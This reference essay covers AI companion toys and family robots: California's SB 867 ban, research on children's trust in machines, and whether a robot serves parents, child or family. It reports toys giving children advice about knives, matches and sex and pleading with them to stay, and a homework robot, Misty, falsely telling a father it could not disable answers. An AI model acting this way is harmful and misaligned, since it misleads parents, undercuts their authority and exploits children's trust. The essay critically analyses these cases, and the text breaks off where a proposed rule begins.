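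Common Sense Media claims more than this evidence supports when it states that the toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features, and that young children cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people. Adult testers can find such features, but they can't observe a child becoming attached to a toy. The second claim is too broad, since the Canadian five-year-olds, for example, mostly knew that a robot had gears inside. Many children know that a machine is not a person but may still trust it too much.

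### What California's law covers

California's governor signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The law stops sales of toys with companion chatbots from 1 January 2027 until it expires on 1 January 2031.

The age limit fell from 18 to 16 while the bill was in the legislature, which makes no difference to toys for preschoolers. *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, refers to toys for children under 18, and Hinduja gave the same age in August. Padilla's later *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* gives 16, as does the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

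The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". A coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026, and Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. Because the definition covers marketing, a seller could not easily avoid the law by changing the age setting if the rest of the listing was aimed at preschoolers.

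A companion chatbot, in the law's definition, is an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives adaptive, human-like responses. It must also be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. There are three exceptions:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, research within a company or technical help;
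- bots in video games that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses.

Kumma and Grok seem to fit the definition easily. Miko 3 is a harder case because it forgot almost everything between prompts in PIRG's tests. Its maker, Miko, could argue that a robot that can't remember a child's favourite colour can't sustain a relationship. A court might reply that the company sold the robot as a best friend and that the robot told users how much they meant to it.

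The definition addresses social trust much better than competence trust. A toy that answered questions about animals without claiming friendship or remembering the child might remain legal, even if one in ten of its answers were wrong. If a manufacturer removed the friendly talk to comply, children would have one less reason to trust the toy too much, but it would still give wrong answers confidently.

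It is also unclear how the law would apply to caregiving robots. A robot advertised for hide-and-seek could well be a toy. A company that sold a similar robot to parents as a tutor or household helper could argue that the robot was not for play, even though a child might spend more time with it and depend on it more.

The ban covers making, selling and exchanging the toys, and possessing them with intent to sell or exchange them, so families may keep the ones they have. Enforcement relies on civil lawsuits, in which courts can award damages and legal fees and order a company to stop, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026).

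### Would a pause make children safer?

Children Now, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and a California Legislature analysis lists the state's PIRG branch among the supporters. The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0.

Children Now's *SB 867* (2026) begins its case with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) also refers to evidence that companion chatbots are addictive and to cases of suicide. These are serious reasons to worry about chatbots, but indirect evidence about toys, because a teenager in a private romance with an app is in a very different position from a four-year-old talking to a toy bear in the kitchen.

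A better argument for the pause is that toys were giving young children technology not meant for them. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that it allowed no users under 13, yet toy companies were using its models in products for much younger children. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a US Senate committee that bots which interfere with young children's bonds with caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". The older case against robot carers rests on a similar concern. If neither the model's developer nor the toy's maker can say how years of use would affect a small child, it seems reasonable to require them to find out before the toy is sold.

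Padilla's office said the pause was meant to allow time to develop safety regulations. Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, objects that a ban on sales would prevent the research that good regulations need. An afternoon in a laboratory can't show what a year of ordinary use does to a child, and Hinduja argues that researchers must study this while the toys are in homes. He expects that otherwise people will know about as little in 2031 as they do now.

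The ban makes such research harder but does not rule it out. Californian families can keep the toys they own, and families in other states can still buy them unless their own laws or shops prevent it. Researchers could also lend toys to volunteers, much as an earlier team gave smart speakers to 18 families, although in California they might need legal advice first. Lending toys would probably teach them more than studying families who bought one, since those families may differ from the ones who don't. The law also bans manufacture and has no exception for research, so a Californian university that built a safer talking toy to test with children might break the law.

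Hinduja's objection is strongest when applied to what SB 867 leaves out. The law does not fund studies, require anyone to write safety standards, or set conditions for toys to return to the market. If legislators do nothing more, the ban will end in 2031 and the same toys could go back on sale.

He also argues that public scrutiny already works. After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy withdrew Kumma and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access. When the bear returned, it no longer explained how to light a fire or talked about sex. PIRG's 2026 tests, which came after Hinduja's article, support him on Kumma, but they also found that Alilo's bunny still had problems after a year of bad publicity and that a panda from another company gave much the same advice about knives and matches. Public scrutiny got one toy fixed, but it depends on somebody testing every new toy,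 and children may have owned a toy for months before it is tested.

He also writes that Kumma told "a child" where to find knives and matches in the original test, when it had told an adult researcher. Supporters of the ban could easily make the same slip, which makes the evidence of harm to children seem more direct than it is.

He also complains that the ban treats careful and careless companies alike. He imagines one toy that gives parents transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and has working controls, and another that offers none of this. Grok and Kumma differed in roughly this way in 2025. Under SB 867, Curio would lose its Californian sales despite its better safeguards, so it has little reason to improve them for that market before 2031. A law that set standards could reward the better toy if regulators knew what to measure. A transcript would help a parent notice that a toy had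 given advice about matches, but the child might already have acted on it.

Hinduja adds that the ban doesn't cover phones and tablets, although chatbots on those devices reach many more children. In a national survey that he and Justin Patchin conducted, three in five American teenagers said they had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. This is a good argument that lawmakers chose the wrong product for teenagers, but it is weaker for children of three or four, who can't type and are less likely to have their own phone. Murray and colleagues point out that a talking toy may be one of the first ways such a child gets information from the internet.

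He also rejects the idea that a toy's soft body makes it especially dangerous. Children have long loved teddy bears and told them secrets, and psychologists consider this healthy. He thinks lawmakers should regulate what the bear says. But a child imagines an ordinary bear's replies, while a chatbot can introduce ideas she never had, including that it will be lonely without her. Rules about content could address this if they covered emotional appeals as well as knives and sex.

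Retailers may change what children can buy faster than legislators do. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of the toys and introducing strict safety checks for new ones. Unlike California's ban, these checks could let a careful manufacturer resume sales before 2031.

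The European Union has no equivalent pause, but since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers AI in any product, including tablet apps and plush toys, and has no expiry date.

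A regulator would struggle to use this rule against a toy that only asks a child to stay. Ten extra minutes with Miko 3 would hardly count as significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the toy's pleas kept a lonely child away from other children for months, but the regulator would need evidence that the toy was responsible. A California court would only need to decide whether the product was a toy with a companion chatbot and whether somebody had made it or offered it for sale.

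## Attempts to correct children's trust in machines

Banning the sale of some machines doesn't help children judge the ones that remain. Researchers have looked for ways to bring children's trust in a machine closer to how trustworthy the machine is. Most of their experiments with robots and chatbots involved children of about eight or older, and some of the best evidence about preschoolers comes from experiments with human speakers.

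### A game with an AI partner that was partly wrong

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, built a biology game that children played with an AI partner. They recruited 12 children aged 8 to 10 and got usable records from 11. Each child first read a card of facts and made a judgment. The AI then offered a suggestion that was incomplete or partly wrong, and the child chose whether to accept it, question it or look for more evidence.

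One child accepted the AI's suggestion, five questioned it, three looked for evidence, and two never made a choice. Of the five who questioned it, three explained what was wrong with the idea, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one simply doubted it.

Much of the prompting came from the game, which had children form an opinion before they heard the AI's and then listed questioning and checking as options. A robot at home usually answers without such prompts. The AI's suggestion was always at least partly wrong, so a child who distrusted everything would have done perfectly. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to include some correct suggestions.

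The AI spoke like a friend to one group of children, like a tool to a second, and switched between the two styles with a third. All four children who heard the friendly version questioned it, so its friendliness did not stop them. Of the children who heard the tool-like version, two looked for evidence and one questioned it. The groups are too small to compare, and the reported counts imply five children in the tool-like group, although the researchers assigned four to each.

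The switching version used a running trust score. In each round, the program scored the child's words, choices, actions and response time, then updated the total:

new total = λ × old total + (1 − λ) × this round's score

The constant λ sets how much earlier rounds count. A score that suggested over-reliance made the AI more factual, and one that suggested too little reliance or engagement made it friendlier. But the formula does not include whether the AI was right, so a child who accepted three good suggestions could get the same score as one who accepted three bad ones.

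### Chatbots that children designed

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, asked 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 to build their own chatbots, and the learners made 119. They wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and set sliders from 1 to 3 for traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits.

Younger learners preferred more confident chatbots, with an average confidence setting of 2.68 among second- and third-graders, 2.62 at ages 10 to 13 and 2.29 at ages 14 to 18. The oldest group chose the most openness about limits. Younger children may have trusted a chatbot more if it sounded sure, but they may also have turned up "confidence" because adults praise it in children. The researchers did not interview the youngest group, and each age group attended a different kind of workshop.

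Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds considered a chatbot trustworthy if it did what it was designed to do, even if that was to give false answers. Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots the students made were meant to give wrong answers or talk nonsense. One student, who had made both a false chatbot and a science chatbot, called the two trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This idea makes sense for the designer, who knows which chatbot is false, but it would not help a child who doesn't know what her toy is meant to do, especially if it is meant to keep her playing.

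A teacher reported a more social reason from the youngest group, where one child could not trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten a whole picnic.

The workshops also taught students that chatbots make things up, and the two older groups reported understanding this better afterwards. Yet the 10- to 13-year-olds still made their finished chatbots sound very confident. Knowing that chatbots can be wrong evidently did not make these students want a less confident one.

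The building tool may also have misled the students, because it was designed to give false answers when their instructions were vague and to stop once the instructions were clear. One student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and found that this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked because it made the instructions clearer, which switched off the planted errors. Clear instructions would not guarantee correct answers from an ordinary chatbot.

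### Telling children what a robot lacks

Adults often try to correct a child's idea of a robot by explaining that it is only a machine. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of such explanations. In the study, 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children which human capacities the robot lacked, explaining for example that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. She made unrelated remarks to the other half, such as that fairy tales often have dragons in them. The robot said the same things to both groups.

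The explanations strongly affected what children believed about the robot. Children who heard them rated the robot 1.60 on a five-point scale of human-like qualities, against 3.53 for the others. Some may just have been repeating what they had heard, but questions that matched the explanations less closely also showed a large difference (2.22 against 3.53). Trust was also lower (3.89 against 4.33), while closeness hardly differed.

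Van Straten and colleagues defined trust as belief in another's benevolence and honesty, which is social trust. They did not test whether children would believe a false statement from the robot. Trust varied much more among the children who had heard the explanations, which suggests that the explanations affected some children much more than others.

A robot can give such explanations itself. *Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023) reports an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which a robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it. Perhaps children find it harder to feel close to a robot that says it has no feelings than to one whose limits someone else describes.

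Facts about how a robot works seem to matter less. When van Straten, Peter and Kühne let children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was controlling the robot, the children thought it less autonomous and less human-like, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much as other children did. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2013) tested whether it mattered if a robot was introduced to young children as a machine or as a social agent before a ten-minute game. The introduction made only subtle differences to where the children looked and, according to van Straten and colleagues, did not change what they believed about the robot's mind. One introduction is much less than 14 reminders, so the children's age may not be why it had so little effect.

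Van Straten and colleagues questioned the children straight after the session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Some of the correction may come with time anyway. *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024) describes a study in which eight- and nine-year-olds answered questions in six rounds. They saw the robot as most human-like after first meeting it, and less so later.

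The most useful finding for manufacturers may be that honesty about a robot's limitations does little to stop children from befriending it. Van Straten told the University of Amsterdam (2021) that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations, so it may be possible to gain the benefits of such a friendship without deceiving them. The later drop in closeness suggests that honesty does weaken the friendship somewhat when the robot does the explaining.

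### A robot that says it is unsure

A robot could also say "I'm not sure" about particular answers. Four-year-olds notice when a person says this. According to Queen's University's *Trust comes when you admit what you don’t know*, they can learn a new word in one go from a confident teacher. Recordings of the children's brain activity suggest that when the teacher sounds unsure, they remember the event but do not learn the word.

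Younger children find it harder than older ones to weigh a speaker's confidence against her record. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds films of two women talking about animals. One woman shrugged and said "I guess", while the other said "Oh, I know!" Children who knew nothing else about the women believed the confident one 59% of the time. Another group first heard her make confident mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right every time. In that group, children older than about five years and one month believed the confident woman only 32% of the time, but the younger half still believed her 49% of the time. Two-thirds of the younger children could say which woman had been right, so most had not simply forgotten.

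Children may even penalise a speaker who hedges at the right moments. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was always confident, while the other was unsure only when she was wrong. Five- and six-year-olds later believed the witness who was always confident. Adults believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong, unless they had to think about something else at the same time.

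Hedging on everything would be even worse. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports that by age five, children preferred to learn from people who had told them something informative, even if the children did not know whether it was true, rather than from people who had said only true but uninformative things. If a robot never commits to an answer, a child may prefer to learn from a toy that says more.

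A hedge is therefore useful only if it comes with the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a robot gives 100 answers, ten of them false, and says "I'm not sure" about 15. If those 15 include eight of the false ones, a child who ignores the unsure answers is left with two false answers among the other 85. If the robot hedges at random, she is left with about eight or nine. Either way she loses some true answers, but random hedging helps her avoid only one or two false ones.

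There is less evidence about machines. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. This is a change in behaviour, but the study was not specifically about young children.

### Admitting mistakes and correcting them

An apology can restore trust without making the robot more reliable, as Flanagan's naming game suggested. A better way for a robot to repair trust is to start being right again. Di Dio and colleagues tested this in the last part of their guessing game with children aged three to nine, after the partner had guessed wrongly for several rounds. The children began following its guesses again, but they took about 1.2 rounds longer to do so than at the start. The delay was similar whether the partner was a robot or a person.

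That caution seems reasonable, since a partner that has made a series of errors deserves less trust than one that has made none. But each game lasted no more than about 20 minutes. The games show how quickly children will follow a robot again, but not whether they have unlearned anything false it told them.

At home, the child's false belief is usually the bigger problem. If a robot has told a child that bats are birds and only says "sorry, I made a mistake", she may still believe it. The robot would have to say which statement was wrong and give the right answer. Five-year-olds can probably use such a correction even if it comes some time later, since many in Schütte's experiment revised an old belief when they learned that its source was unreliable.

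A robot should also not correct itself too readily. One high school student in the workshops found that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness kept defending its errors, while one at medium settings accepted correction. But a chatbot that changes its answer whenever a child objects will also abandon correct ones. The ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (2026) describes an Australian pilot workshop where children aged six to nine compared a chatbot that always agreed with a more careful one. The organisers have not yet reported what the children thought of the two chatbots.

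### Sources, people and books

Van Brummelen and colleagues, cited by Ozturk and colleagues, taught children about voice assistants and found that the children's trust shifted most when they learned where the assistants get their information. This changed how the children saw the assistants, but it is harder for children to use a source to decide which statements to keep.

*Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* describes experiments in which children learned from a credible website and a non-credible one. Before a memory test, researchers warned some of the children to ignore the non-credible site. Only the warned 10- to 12-year-olds did better than chance at distinguishing what they had learned from each site. A four-year-old will probably get nothing from hearing "I found this on a website." "Your mum told me" might mean more to her, though these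 experiments did not test that.

The robot could instead send the child to another person. *Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024) reviews experiments in which four-year-olds mostly chose to ask a person rather than a search engine, while five-year-olds and adults preferred the search engine. In another experiment, six-year-olds preferred to look something up on a touchscreen rather than in a book. A four-year-old may therefore go willingly to her father with a question, while an older child might need more persuading. No robot sent children to someone else in these experiments, so they don't show whether children would follow a robot's advice to do so.

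A child who checks a robot's claim and finds it false may still not say that the robot was wrong. In *The quest for truth*, some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found that it was false. Of these children, 29% still agreed with the claim when the adult had a local accent, and 43% did when the accent was foreign. They may have been polite, as some children were with Robovie. A parent can learn more about what a child believes by watching what she does next than by asking her whether the robot was right.

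### Honest technology

Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze propose a broader remedy. They argue that people of different ages trust machines too much in different ways. Young children readily treat a machine as a social being and may give it unwarranted social trust. Older children and adults are less likely to be misled by its social features but more inclined to believe the information it gives. They cite an experiment in which every adult followed a robot guide during what seemed to be a fire, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

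They therefore suggest that machines for young children might need fewer social features, and that adults should teach children early what machines can and cannot do. They also want researchers to compare the same design across age groups before companies rely on it.

The proposal fits the talking toys well, since many of them are built around friendship. But removing a machine's eyes and friendly manner may also make it harder for three-year-olds to judge the machine by its past accuracy. Brink and Wellman's three-year-olds used past accuracy to choose between two Nao robots, but not reliably between two faceless machines. It would probably be safer to start by removing claims of friendship and pleas for the child to stay.

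The evidence that older children trust machines more also needs some caution, because much of it comes from experiments on whom they prefer to ask. Preferring a search engine to a person is overtrust only if the search engine is less reliable on that question, and for many facts it is more reliable. Hoehl and colleagues also point out that today's young children are growing up with different machines than older children did, so some of the differences between age groups may not be due to age.

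### Disclaimers and a record of mistakes

One objection to most of these remedies is that preschoolers can't use a disclaimer. To benefit from "robots sometimes make mistakes", a child has to remember it, notice that it applies to the answer she has just heard, and resist believing that answer. Warnings about websites barely helped children under ten, and the explanations that lowered trust in robots did so in children aged eight to ten.

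This objection is strong against general warnings, such as a notice on the box or a speech when the robot is switched on. It is weaker against having the robot express doubt about a single answer, because four-year-olds learn less from a teacher who sounds unsure of a word.

A more promising approach is to let children see the machine's mistakes. Preschoolers already track who has been right, and Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) found in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* that hearing errors can also make them check more. In two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven, some heard only true statements, while others heard some false ones they could recognise. The children then judged a claim about something new. In one version, described in Scientific American, the false statements were about animals and the new claim was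 about how many eyes aliens called zorpies had. The zorpies wore sunglasses, and a child could tap any of the 20 to remove its sunglasses and count its eyes.

Children who had heard more falsehoods about animals checked more of the aliens, called zorpies. This is the best evidence that a remedy can change what preschoolers do, because the children looked for evidence themselves and on a new subject. But they did so within the same short exercise, and could check an alien easily by tapping it. Orticio told Pohl, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that checking facts in real life is very hard. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* reports that children get better at choosing a useful test between the ages of four and seven, so a four-year-old may want to check a robot's claim but not know how.

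The mistakes must also be ones that children notice and take into account. *Trust issues* describes an experiment in which children could find most of the errors on a webpage when prompted, but did not seem to use them to reject the page.

A home robot makes few mistakes that a four-year-old can catch, so its maker would have to create chances for her to catch some. Every evening, the robot could guess how many socks are in a drawer and then count them with her. Its wrong guesses would be real mistakes, and she would see them. Parents could also look up one of the robot's answers with her each day. She might learn from this that the robot is sometimes wrong, but not that it is less reliable on some topics, such as berries, than on others, such as socks.

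### A berry in the garden

When a wrong answer could poison a four-year-old, she needs the robot to judge for her how far its answer can be trusted. Suppose four-year-old Nora holds up a red berry in the garden and asks a caregiving robot, "Can I eat this?" The robot's software is 95% sure that the berry is a redcurrant.

A badly calibrated robot answers, "Yes! That's a redcurrant. Redcurrants are yummy!" It sounds as sure as it does when it says what noise a cow makes, and Nora eats the berry.

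Another robot might say, "I think it's a redcurrant, but I can make mistakes, so always check with a grown-up." This is more accurate but not much safer, because Nora has still heard that the thing in her hand is probably food, and she may eat it before checking with a grown-up.

A better answer starts by telling her what to do. "No, don't eat it," says the robot. "I'm not sure what kind of berry it is, and some berries can make you very ill. Put it down on the step."

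"But Granny has these," says Nora.

"They do look like Granny's. Some bad berries look like that too. I'm calling Dad so he can come and see."

The robot is unsure whether the berry is safe, but it firmly tells Nora not to eat it. If it said yes every time it was 95% sure, it would be wrong about one berry in 20. That error rate would be reasonable for naming dinosaurs, but not for deciding what to eat. Nora loses at most a snack by waiting, so the robot should say no even if it is 99% sure. It also calls her father itself, so that she doesn't have to carry the berry around the house looking for him.

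The robot's firmness matters even more if someone else is in the garden. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues imagine a child whose sibling has been wrong before but confidently recommends a wild mushroom. If Nora's brother says he knows the berry is fine, and the robot only says it isn't sure, she may well believe her brother.

The robot should not refuse everything, though. If Nora asks about the strawberries her father just put in her bowl, it should say, "Yes, Dad put those out for you." If it warned her about those too, she would have less reason to listen to it in the garden.

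## A father, a daughter and a robot that helps with homework

In the spring of 2025, an American father and his two daughters, aged 11 and 9, tried out a robot called Misty at home. Misty asked one of the girls whether she would like another maths question. Her father then asked the robot if he could turn off its answers while she did her homework, and she begged him not to. Misty told him it understood his concern but could not turn off its ability to answer questions. It suggested that he encourage her to try the homework on her own first and ask for help only if she needed it. The girl sighed and asked, "Why do you have to say that?" She also said she could still ask Google.

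The exchange appears in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed 14 families with a child between 9 and 12, showed ten of them a working prototype, and then left a robot with each of those ten for about a week. The father met Misty during the second round of visits, each about an hour long. A commercial language model generated the robot's conversation, so probably nobody had planned its answer.

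The father got sensible advice but not what he had asked for, and he would have had to enforce the advice himself. The robot's claim that it couldn't do what he asked is also doubtful. It may have had no homework setting, but a language model can usually follow an instruction to give hints instead of answers, and the researchers could have added that instruction. A parent who hears "I can't" from a robot that just hasn't been set up to do something may give up on a reasonable rule.

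The daughter kept her helper for now. But while she was listening, the robot told her father how to limit her use of it, and it didn't ask her what she wanted help with. Her answer would have been useful, because a child who is stuck on one problem needs different help from a child who wants the whole page done. A girl in another family said the robot could help with "ginormous" sheets of 200 times tables. Her father replied at once that he would tell the robot not to do her homework for her.

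Children don't always want as much help as they can get. *Investigating Family Perceptions and Design Preferences for an In-Home Robot*, by Cagiltay, Ho and colleagues, describes design sessions with six families whose children were mostly aged 10 to 12. Some of the children themselves raised concerns about a robot helping with homework. One thought teachers might consider it cheating, and another thought the robot's method might not be the one the maths teacher wanted.

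The Wisconsin researchers suggest that family robots may need to offer adjustable kinds of help. But a parent and child who disagree about the help could also disagree about who controls the setting, so a designer still has to decide whom the robot serves in a disagreement. There are at least three plausible answers: the parents, the child, or the family as a whole.

### The parents' agent

An agent acts for somebody and follows that person's instructions. If Misty had been the father's agent, it would have stopped answering homework questions when he asked, or told him who could make it stop.

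Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives four reasons why parents should usually decide for their children. Most parents care about their children and know them better than outsiders do. They can weigh one family member's interests against another's. They should be free to raise their children by their own values, and families need some freedom from interference to flourish. Diekema was writing about doctors and courts, but all four reasons apply to homework. For example, the robot had spent less than an hour with the daughter, so it had less information about her than her father, who may know that she copies answers when she is tired.

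International law gives parents a similar role. Article 5 of the United Nations *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) requires states to respect parents' responsibilities, rights and duties in guiding their children, and Article 18 gives parents the primary responsibility for raising their children. The Convention binds governments and does not mention robots, but a government that took these articles seriously would be wary of machines that overruled parents on everyday matters.

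When a robot overrules a parent, its idea of what is good for the child will in practice come mostly from the company that built or trained it. If Misty had refused the father because it judged homework help to be good for his daughter, the company's opinion would have overridden his, even though the company would not have to live with the results.

Parents of younger children seem to want a robot that is close to an agent but more active. In *It's Not a Replacement*, Ho, Hubbard and Mutlu (2024) had ten mothers read picture books with their three- to five-year-olds and a robot that asked questions about the maths in the stories. Most of the mothers described the robot as a partner that would take over some of their work, such as thinking up questions, without replacing them.

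Several of these mothers used the robot's answers to persuade their children, saying the children took correction better from someone other than a parent. One thought her child was more likely to trust the robot than her parents because she had never seen it make a mistake. Not having seen a mistake in 40 minutes of reading is a poor reason to trust a robot. An obedient robot could also be dangerous in the hands of a bad parent, because the child might believe it more readily than the parent.

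### The child's trustee

A trustee looks after something for another person's benefit and has to put that person first, even if somebody else appointed the trustee. A family doctor is in a similar position, because the parents may choose and pay the doctor but can't order the doctor to hurt the child.

The best argument for treating a robot this way starts from how little choice a small child has. She didn't pick the robot, can't send it away and often can't tell when it is wrong. Many three-year-olds go on believing an adult who has misled them several times in a row. If a company sells a machine that a child will find hard to doubt, it seems only fair that the machine should act in her interest.

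Two articles of the Convention support this view. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in actions by courts, legislatures, authorities and welfare institutions, and requires services that care for children to meet official standards for safety and supervision. A company that rented out robots as childminders could arguably be such a service. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters that affect her, and requires others to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity.

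A trustee would not simply obey the child. It might well have agreed with the father that the girl should try first, but its reason would have been that trying would help her learn, not that he had said so. If she had fallen badly behind and cried over every page, it might have kept helping her despite his objection.

Acting in a child's best interest is a hard standard to live with, because parents make decisions every day that are not the best possible for their children. Diekema points out that driving his children along while he fetches a coffee and a video is certainly not in their best interest. A robot that took "best interest" literally would object to the trip. The Convention, however, makes the child's interests "the paramount consideration" in adoption but only "a primary consideration" in general, which leaves room for parents' own wishes.

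### The harm threshold

Instead of asking what is best for the child, Diekema asks when a parent's decision is bad enough for someone else to step in. This is the harm threshold. In his version, the state may override parents who refuse medical treatment if their refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives. He sets eight conditions:

- the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm;
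- the harm is imminent;
- the treatment is necessary to prevent it;
- the treatment has been shown to work;
- its benefits outweigh its burdens by clearly more than those of the parents' choice;
- no option that intrudes less on the parents would prevent the harm;
- the state would do the same in all similar cases;
- most parents would find the intervention reasonable.

A child's need for a lifesaving blood transfusion easily justifies overruling the parents, whatever their religion. Diekema contrasts this with the case of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with an aggressive cancer whose parents refused chemotherapy. The treatment gave him a less than 40% chance of surviving, and he would die without it. The state's supreme court sided with the parents because the treatment was so toxic and dangerous. A serious risk to the child therefore justifies intervening only if the intervention would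 also leave the child clearly better off.

Diekema wants any intervention to go no further than the danger requires. If a child with a deep, dirty wound needs a tetanus vaccine, the state may insist on that vaccine but may not add one for chickenpox. A robot could follow the same principle by stopping a child from eating something poisonous without also taking away her sweets.

Critics object that "significant" and "serious" are as vague as "best interest". Diekema accepts that someone will always have to interpret these words, but replies that people will at least be arguing about the right question. Taylor, a bioethicist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, argues instead that the test should be whether the harm comes from a parent failing in a duty to the child, rather than how severe the harm is. The two tests can give different results for small cruelties, which may breach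 a parent's duty without seriously harming the child.

The father's homework rule isn't close to either line. But a robot can't use Diekema's threshold unchanged, because he had courts in mind, which can hear both sides and take days to decide. A robot may have to decide in two seconds, from a poor camera angle. It should therefore need very strong reasons to physically restrain a child. It can call her father for weaker reasons, since a needless call would barely inconvenience him.

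### The family's mediator

Misty's answer came closest to mediation. It acknowledged the father's worry, kept some help for the daughter and left them to work out the rest. The case for mediating is that family arguments about homework, screens and bedtime seldom have one right answer. Parents and children settle them by talking, which is part of how children learn to live with other people. A robot that ruled for either side would cut that conversation short.

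Some families also say that a robot makes arguments less heated. Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, put a wheeled robot called Temi into eight homes for four days to remind the family about routines. Every family had a child between 7 and 14. One mother said that when her son argued about going to bed, the robot answered calmly and told him it understood why he might not want to go yet. Others liked that the reminders came from a neutral party.

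It is unclear how neutral the robots were. Parents had helped plan what Temi would say and when. Another mother, whose son wanted to play with his toys instead of helping in the kitchen, jokingly asked Temi whether it had anything to say about family cooperation. It gave a little speech on why cooperation mattered, which supported her side of the argument. A parent in the Wisconsin homework study called Misty "a neutral third party" because it told the children when it was time to do things. But the times came from the family's own schedule, so Misty was repeating the family's rules, which the children resisted less when they came from the robot.

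Parents may find this useful, but it depends partly on the child not noticing who made the rule. If the robot said "Mum wants you to brush your teeth now", it might lose some of its advantage over Mum. That loss seems acceptable, because the child would know whom to argue with and would not learn to treat the robot as an authority in its own right. Children in earlier design sessions were already wary of giving robots that authority.

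A mediator can also make it harder for people to reconcile. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a child who loses a clapping game and pushes the robot in frustration. A parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot notices that the child is upset, puts a game on its screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. This would probably calm the child, but it might keep parent and child from making up. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that researchers test how a robot could help a child reconnect with other people in the room, as well as how it could distract the child.

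Mediation also takes time, so it is no use when a child is about to run into traffic. And it needs two parties who can bargain on equal terms, which a four-year-old can't do with a parent who can unplug the robot mediating between them.

### Does it matter who owns the robot?

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll, with 325 responses, on whether a robot should simply obey whoever paid for it. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In a second case, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

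In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it thought it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

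Respondents to an online poll about robot ethics may not be typical, but the shift is large and hard to defend. The drink does the same damage to Emma's health whoever bought the robot. Respondents may have been using ownership as a rough sign of who had the right to decide, which makes some sense for an adult who buys a machine to serve her. It makes much less sense for a child, because her parents will nearly always have paid for the robot. Even if it were a gift from her grandmother, a five-year-old would not gain the right to decide her own bedtime by owning it.

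Some children think ownership should matter. A 12-year-old boy in Cagiltay's sessions proposed a points system in which homework was worth 5, work was worth 6, and the owner's requests got 2 extra points. An owner who needed help with homework would score 7 and could take the robot from somebody using it for work. This is a neat way to decide whose turn it is, but it doesn't determine which requests the robot should refuse.

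### A candidate rule

None of the three roles works alone. An agent might carry out a cruel order, a trustee might overrule parents about everything, and a mediator might still be talking when the child reached the road. The following rule, which is this reference's own proposal, takes something from each:

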